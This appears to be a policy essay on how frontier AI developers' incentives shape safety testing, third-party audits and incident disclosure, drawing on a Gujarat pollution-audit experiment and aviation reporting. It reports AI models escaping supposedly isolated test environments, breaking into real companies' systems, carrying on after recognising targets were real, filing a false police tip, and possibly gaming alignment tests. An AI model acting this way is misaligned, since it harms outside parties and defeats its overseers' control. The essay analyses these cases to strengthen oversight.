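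It is unclear who made this decision. OpenAI wrote that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI formally made the choice, but Fable 5 was still offline at the time, and refusing the request must have looked risky.

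The clearest example of poor test results delaying a launch came on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had found that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. Amodei added that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

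A careful developer should accept a six-week delay. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company had other reasons to launch late, but evaluators with access like an employee's could find out. Careful testing may also help Anthropic recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates give them that reason. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but competition for scarce researchers is a plausible reason to take testing seriously.

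### How to get a reassuring result

In September Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cited the remark as proof that a long report isn't necessarily complete. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

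Choosing which test results to publish can make them weaker evidence of safety, even if each one is accurate. Suppose a safe model passes any given test 90% of the time, a dangerous model passes 30% of the time, and a reader initially thinks the two equally likely. If the developer announces a single test in advance and the model passes, the reader should be 75% confident that it is safe. Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests and publishes one that the model passed. The published result looks the same, but a dangerous model has an 83% chance of passing at least one of the five, so the reader should be only about 55% confident that the model is safe.

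Running out of time has a similar effect, and a developer can benefit from a rushed test without hiding anything. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs on average, testers with time for 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. With time for only 300, they have a 26% chance, so they will usually report in good faith that they saw nothing.

Outside reviews can also come too late to affect how a developer uses its models. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models in November, after the company had already used those models over the summer.

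Developers can also train models to pass safety tests without intending to. If a company trains a model on situations that resemble its tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations. Companies report results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Newer models also recognise tests more often, as the UK AI Security Institute found with Claude models in October 2026, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

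### Which remedies change the incentive

Developers could register their tests in advance, much as medical journals require for drug trials. Before Heron finished training, its developer would give an outside body a list of its planned tests, the thresholds and the number of runs. If the list had five tests and the system card reported four, readers could assume Heron had done badly on the fifth. Registration would therefore reduce the incentive to report selectively, as long as somebody compared the two documents. It wouldn't stop a developer from registering easy tests or running the tests privately before registering them.

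Letting evaluators set their own criteria could address the problem of easy tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define the measures instead of merely confirming results on those a company has picked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, for hacking tests, the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money. But the UK institute's experience suggests that independent criteria won't put much pressure on a developer that can refuse the test.

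Keeping test questions secret mainly makes the results more accurate, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. It gives developers no new reason to act on a bad result, and it can hide a badly designed test. The US government finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News reported that the government had not published the framework by 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Information reported that it later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The government could keep the questions secret and still publish what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

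Checks after release do more to change incentives. A developer gains less from rushing a test if it expects others to find what it missed. Fable's suspension showed how much a developer can lose when that happens. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a leading Democratic senator's proposal for continuous testing by government and third parties, with penalties still to be decided. Such checks can't undo harm that has already happened, and they would miss models that a company uses only internally unless testers had access to them.

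Responses to evaluation findings also need to be proportionate. If a minor jailbreak can lead to a recall, developers have a reason to discourage people from looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first. The scale is a sensible idea, but the companies writing it are among those it would be used to judge.

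None of these remedies lets an evaluator hold back a model. In his November essay in CyberScoop, Amodei favours blocking the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist, with a federal centre deciding when a pause is warranted. Under such a rule, a developer in a hurry to launch would have a reason to build better safeguards, but it could also launch sooner by making a dangerous model look safe. The case for a power to delay releases therefore depends on having someone other than the developer choose the tests.

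## Can outside auditors check a company that pays them?

Suppose Heron's developer raised the threshold for extra safeguards from 20 to 30 after the model scored 24 in its hacking test. An outside tester who repeated the test would also get about 24 and agree that Heron was below the threshold. To learn that the threshold had moved, someone would have to read earlier drafts of the policy or talk to the staff who wrote it.

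An outside auditor can check a company that pays it. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor that reports a problem may lose the contract.

### What an audit adds to a test

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify what the company claims about safety and security, and compare its conduct with a standard, such as the law, good industry practice or the company's own framework. The auditors would test models, read incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions, and interview staff, who may reveal that a team skips a check the written procedure requires. They would also look at how the company uses its computers, because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean it has trained a model it hasn't mentioned.

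Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about one model can give the wrong idea of the company:

- The company has other, riskier models, such as one with fewer restrictions for a particular customer, or one that only its own staff use.
- It changes the audited model's settings afterwards, for instance by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately are unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request but help with it when a user splits it between several chats.
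- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights aren't.

They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; models doing things nobody intended, such as deleting important files; theft of models or data; and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. They tested this list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The four categories covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This is a sensible check, though past incidents can't show whether the list covers disasters that haven't happened yet. They also deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

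### How much an audit can prove

The four assurance levels from Brundage and colleagues differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. The costs and dates in the table are rough guesses from January 2026, and the dates assume that somebody invests in the necessary methods.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor works with | What it can conclude | What it could miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
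| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one model, some internal documents, a few interviews | There are no glaring problems with this system | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
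| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and records, with continuous monitoring | There are no large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to the rules even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

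Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first level 1 audits.

The step from level 1 to level 2 probably matters most for developers' incentives. At level 1, a developer can do well by writing good documents, because the auditor largely believes them. Heron's auditor would probably accept the threshold of 30. At level 2, the auditor reads the decision records and would have a good chance of finding the change, unless the company had kept it out of the records. Cost is a weak excuse for a frontier developer to refuse a level 2 audit, since $1 million is well under 1% of what a leading model costs to train.

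Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, so the paper proposes different triggers for review. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the model's settings for changes. A certificate would lapse when the facts behind it changed. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. This would give developers a reason to open their records, just as suspicious customers would give them a reason to publish.

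### Why it matters who pays

In most audit markets, the company being audited picks the auditor, agrees the scope and fee, receives the report and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Each step gives the company some influence over the audit.

A developer that pays for its own audit can start by looking for a lenient firm. Even if every firm is honest, a developer that approaches several is more likely to find one that will accept a weak safeguard, just as a dangerous model is more likely to pass at least one of five tests than to pass a single test. The developer can then limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. It can also bargain over the fee, which a firm can lower by skipping some of the work.

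Then the auditor finds a problem and has to decide what to write. If it cares only about money, it will report the problem when

(chance that someone exposes a false report) × (loss if they do) > (chance that honesty loses the client) × (value of the client).

Suppose a client would earn an auditor $200,000 a year in profit for five years, and an honest report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. Honesty then costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If a false report has only a 5% chance of being exposed, the loss from exposure would have to be more than $10 million to make honesty the more profitable choice, and a small audit firm may not be worth that much.

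If someone other than the developer assigned the auditor, the developer couldn't replace it, and the right-hand side would fall to zero. The auditor could still save money by skipping work, or take a bribe, so someone would also need to check the audits.

A ban on fees that depend on the result is sensible, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves most of this problem unsolved. Even an evaluator that takes no money may soften its findings if it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

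### An experiment with pollution audits

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Most of the factories in the experiment described below dye or process textiles.

The rules already included familiar safeguards. Auditors needed qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

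These safeguards did not produce honest audits. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, and some paid as little as 10,000, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator wasn't acting on them.

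Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to it for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small profit.
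3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these repeat visits "backchecks".
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

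The next table covers all the pollutants and uses the study's estimates.

| Share of readings over the legal limit | According to auditors | According to backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | About 16% | About 44% |
| New system | About 33% | About 39% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

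About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new system were also polluting less than the rest, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the average was 191 and the legal limit was 30.

This second result is less secure than the first. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also increased the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11, although they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

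The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. It had used those penalties in the year before the experiment, when it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The changes also support one another. If nobody checked the readings, an assigned auditor could take the fee and invent them. And even with some checking, a factory that could choose its auditor would look for a lenient one.

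The payments rewarded auditors for accuracy, whatever they found. Bova and colleagues found that bounties for catching offenders stop paying once companies behave, and payments for accuracy avoid this flaw.

### The rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on them to grade complicated bundles of mortgages and other debts, but the sellers of those bundles usually paid for the grades. Many bundles with the highest grade later failed.

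Duflo and colleagues cite research from 2011 suggesting that the rating agencies' business interests affected their grades, although the agencies may also have misunderstood the products. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged debt bundles more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades, so at least some people at the agency understood the debt better than its published ratings implied. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

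These comparisons suggest that hiring better experts wouldn't have been enough, because the issuing team had reasons to ignore what its colleagues knew. But the comparisons aren't experiments, and they can't show how much of the crisis came from the conflict of interest.

The reforms that followed were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, so they would earn something even if the seller disliked the grade. Later legislation restricted the other services the agencies could sell to the same clients. But sellers could still choose the agency. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

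### Changing who chooses and who checks

For AI, a public body could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer. A fund could pay the auditors. If the Accord's six signatories each contributed $3 million a year, the fund could probably cover a level 2 audit of each company at Brundage and colleagues' prices, with money left to check the auditors' work.

Their paper lists other possible payers, including regulators, insurers and business customers. Insurers look attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. However, an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about a disaster that would do far more damage than the policy covers. The paper doesn't recommend any one arrangement because there is little evidence comparing them, but it calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

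Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of firms audited hundreds of similar factories, because there are only a few frontier developers and a biosecurity specialist can't replace an expert on computer security. A firm that audited only the six signatories, for equal fees, would get 17% of its income from each. In other fields, guidelines often treat 10% or 15% from one client as a threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other work. Dependence on one client would matter much less if a fund paid the fees and a public body assigned the clients, because no developer could withdraw its share of the auditor's income.

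Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between a developer and its auditor. Without them, an auditor might go easy on a company they hoped to join. But many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one. The paper suggests that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, while recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

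Embedded auditors may also come to see things as a company's staff do, since they need months or years inside the company to understand it. Some psychologists think that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial, however hard they try. The Gujarat result is encouraging, since the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, so the experiment hardly tests whether auditors embedded at Anthropic would stay impartial.

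Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors. But every auditor in Gujarat was certified, so certification isn't enough when nobody checks the auditors' work.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates failures and imposes fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It might give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether both reach the same conclusions.

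Inspections like these serve much the same purpose as the backchecks in Gujarat. However, American companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Brundage and colleagues note that accounting still struggles with conflicts of interest. A PCAOB for AI would be a real improvement, but the Gujarat experiment supports also taking the choice of auditor away from the developer.

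### Who will audit under the Accord?

The Accord leaves that choice with the developer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it asks for independent assessment without defining who may carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards it is assessing.

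Desai would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on auditors' work. Her article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another working auditor makes a similar appeal and wants rules that protect careful firms from cheaper, careless ones. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, encourage company boards to oversee AI more actively. They write for EY, which sells both audits and advice, and one of them is a partner in its risk consulting business. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and of the AI Underwriting Company.

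All these organisations could gain from rules that require more auditing, and strict entry rules could also shut out competitors, including small non-profits. That is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, such as who would set the qualifications. Even so, the complaint about careless firms is plausible, since in Gujarat the going rate for an audit was well below the cost of doing one properly.

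In early December it was still unclear whom the six companies would hire. Anthropic already works with METR, which since October has had access well beyond level 1. METR might qualify, because the Accord accepts "evaluators" as well as auditors, but METR's first report under the new terms covered only the danger that AI is speeding up AI research. An audit firm would know more about checking records and internal controls, and less about how models behave. Desai argues that a good assessment needs both kinds of expertise. An accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company already offer one such combination, which pairs a standard audit of security controls with tests of AI agents every three months.

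The government could still fill the gap. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. Clayton used to run the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, so he should be familiar with the problem.

The board committees the Accord calls for could protect an auditor from a manager who wants to launch on time. They offer less protection to bystanders, since directors answer to shareholders.

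### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

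Such a body could be less dependent on the companies it checks, because if all the developers funded it, no single one could replace it after a bad result. It could also give every model the same tests, which would make the results easier to compare than those in today's system cards.

But the developers might still control it together. Each wants its rivals to face strict tests, yet they all benefit if the tests are easy. Brundage and colleagues propose an inspector of auditors and suggest that its board have many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, that its money come from several sources, and that more than one government have the power to appoint and remove board members. The same protections would suit a body that tested models.

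The new body would also need some power over developers that failed. American stockbrokers generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. If an AI developer could leave whenever it disliked a result, the new body would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members cleaned up no faster than other companies. Rubio-Licht similarly argues that evaluations become symbolic if nothing happens to a company that fails one.

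Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, proposed in September that developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise to do this and little reason to be lenient. But they might go easy on each other if each expected the same in return, and they would have even more reason than an ordinary auditor to want the trade secrets of the company they were testing.

### Too few experts, too many secrets

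Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. When they wrote, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. They suggest training academics and having big professional firms work with specialists. With that help, they expect there could be enough auditors for broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest.

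Nobody has tested this, and the Gujarat experiment doesn't help much, because the state already had enough trained people to measure pollution. If a government made audits compulsory before there were enough auditors, firms would have a strong incentive to rush the work. It would probably be better to start with level 2 audits of the few most advanced developers.

The worry about secrets is easier to answer, because companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and possible buyers. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on its own devices, and each member of the team can see only part of the evidence. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a frontier developer will accept close inspection, but because the company redacted some material, the public may still not see much of the evidence.

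### When an audit becomes a formality

Audits can turn into box-ticking. A developer that knows the checklist will work on the items on it, and AI may change faster than anyone revises the list. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix the problems testers find.

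Auditors also need a standard to judge against. Existing laws contain few detailed safety requirements, so auditors will often have to judge a developer by its own framework, which may be too vague to violate.

Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit and let auditors choose and change their methods. This would discourage box-ticking and make audits harder to game, but it would also make lazy auditing harder to detect, because two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a company takes safety seriously, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. A reasonable compromise is to backcheck the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the released model is the one the company tested and whether the company changed a threshold after seeing the score, and leave the rest to the auditor's judgement.

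A bad audit can be worse than none if people believe it. Financial auditors have long complained that the public takes a clean report as a guarantee against fraud, which their work was never designed to give. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system passed 93% of factories for particulates, but the backchecks found only 41% within the limit. Even if every factory within the limit passed, more than half of those that passed were probably over it.

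The regulator in Gujarat at least knew that the reports were unreliable, but a bank choosing an AI model probably wouldn't know whether the model's auditor was any good. The bank could learn more from a report that stated the assurance level, listed what the auditor had not examined, and disclosed who had chosen and paid the auditor.

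## How do incidents and employees' concerns come to light?

Even a thorough auditor sees only part of a company, and failures also happen between audits. Victims or the company's own staff are usually the first to learn of a failure, and sometimes only the staff find out.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model broke into another company's computers during a test. If it publishes an account, four rivals can look for the same fault in their own tests, and each saves 4 units by avoiding an accident. The developer loses 10 units in customers, legal costs and embarrassment. Publishing saves the rivals 16 units in total, but the developer that has to decide whether to publish gets none of that benefit and takes the whole loss.

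The incident may also become public even if the developer doesn't report it. If the developer would lose 30 by being caught hiding it, it does better to publish once the chance of exposure is above one in three. That chance is high when the victim has noticed the break-in and much lower otherwise, so reporting an incident that nobody outside the company knew about is better evidence of its honesty. The incidents of 2026 included some that the victims had noticed and some that they hadn't.

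### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in the week of 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder had spent a weekend moving through its systems and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. An AI agent system had carried out the whole operation, but Hugging Face didn't know whose model it used. The company hired forensic specialists and told law enforcement.

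On 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had breached Hugging Face while it was testing their hacking ability (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). The models had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. A week later OpenAI said they had also got into other services, and *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the number of these at four. On 26 August OpenAI published a full report on its failures, which Washenko (2026) described in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

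OpenAI took responsibility five days after the victim, Hugging Face, went public, and later published facts that made the incident look worse. But Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and investigators were already at work. OpenAI had good reason to expect that someone would trace the attack, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that no one else had noticed.

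### Anthropic checks its own records

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest dating from April. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

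Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

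Since the victims didn't know, this disclosure is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's. It was also easier to make than it would have been a month earlier, because the second company to admit to a problem attracts less blame than the first, and reporters were bound to ask OpenAI's rivals whether their models had done the same. So one company's report can pass on a lesson and also make it easier for the next company to be honest.

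Disclosing first also lets a company choose how to describe the incident. In July Anthropic listed how its case differed from OpenAI's and called it closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, a larger review led Anthropic to describe the models' actions as misaligned. Mythos 5 had still attacked in replays that researchers had edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The review covered 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic also commissioned an investigation from METR. SecurityWeek reports that METR would have access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

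Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

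### The false tip

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

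Anthropic published the case on 9 October along with others, some of which involved federal, state and local government websites. It withheld the organisations' names because some of them had asked it to, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it, and when | When the affected party learned of it | When the public learned of it |
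|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July, over a weekend | Hugging Face, week of 13 July | It found out itself | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| First three Claude incidents | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, for those Anthropic could reach | 30 July |
| False tip to police | 18 July | Anthropic, by early October | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic published quickly after finding the July incidents, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. For incidents like these, slow detection was a bigger problem than secrecy. Anthropic conceded that real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

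The disclosures led to changes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved teams to security work and required each team to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. After the October cases, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

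Ranking developers by how many incidents they have disclosed would be a mistake, because a company that never reads its logs cannot report the incidents in them. Anthropic has probably disclosed the most partly because it searched the hardest.

### Duties to report

The October disclosures led to political pressure on AI companies. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman said that one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during testing, and this case prompted the government to act. On 9 October the administration told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and to fix it immediately, calling this "a critical national security obligation" (quoted in Iowa Public Radio, *Why did an Anthropic AI model file a fake homicide report?*, 2026).

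The instruction came from the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that also set the Accord's deadlines. The Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the administration had not specified any penalties by 12 October, according to *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), from the news digest AiSeek. The charter the Force adopted on 15 October gives it until about mid-February 2027 to advise on how the government should handle AI. The Force has commissioned a report on risks that include "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

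For the instruction to work, companies need to know what counts as rogue behaviour. A model that fills in a form it shouldn't have is very different from one that breaks into a company. If developers had to report every small deviation, officials might miss the serious cases.

State and European laws are more specific.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline after discovery | What a developer must report |
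|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | The state | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
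| The EU's AI Act, under its voluntary code of practice | The European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents involving the most capable models |

The Act itself requires reports "without undue delay", and the code adds the numbers of days for companies that sign it.

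Most of the 2026 incidents probably fell below California's threshold, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI's case arguably counted as deception, but that part of the definition also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe and excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. The European code comes closer to covering these incidents, since the break-in at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, although it is less clear how the rules apply to a model that isn't yet on sale. Other developers can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, so they miss many lessons if a law covers only disasters.

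California also keeps the reports confidential and from 2027 will publish only an anonymous yearly summary, so customers can't use the information to avoid a careless developer.

All these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident. If Anthropic had discovered the false tip on 1 October, a 15-day limit would have let it wait until 16 October, 90 days after the event. A shorter limit wouldn't have helped much. A duty to monitor tests would help more, as would a larger penalty for an incident that the company should have noticed but someone else found first.

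Bills in Congress would add further duties. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Warner, is meant to improve the tracking of AI incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, described by Faegre Drinker (2026), would require companies to be able to shut down their models and to report any shutdown to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

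### How pilots report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but had no good way to warn other airlines.

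The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA cannot punish pilots and has no airline to protect. Its analysts read each report, remove identifying details, and warn the industry about hazards. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

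The FAA encourages reports with a limited immunity. If it later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will waive the fine or suspension provided that

- the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it;
- the violation was unintentional and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

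The FAA can still record the violation. The system excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes information about them to the authorities. Airlines must separately notify accident investigators. So aviation combines compulsory reports of disasters with protected reports of near misses. Frontier AI has the beginnings of compulsory disaster reporting but very little protected reporting of near misses.

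In the example at the start, the developer might lose 2 instead of 10 by reporting if the report were confidential and came with immunity. It would then report whenever it thought the chance of exposure was above about 7%, instead of 33%.

The comparison has limits. NASA's promise of anonymity works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report that a large American developer's model escaped from a test could come from only a handful of companies, and their rivals might guess which. The NASA scheme also protects mainly individuals, whereas the company usually decides whether to report an AI incident. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer parallel. Airlines avoid a fine if they report a violation before the FAA learns of it, stop it at once and carry out an agreed repair. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would probably have qualified for this protection for its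 July incidents, but a developer that waited for the victim to publish would not.

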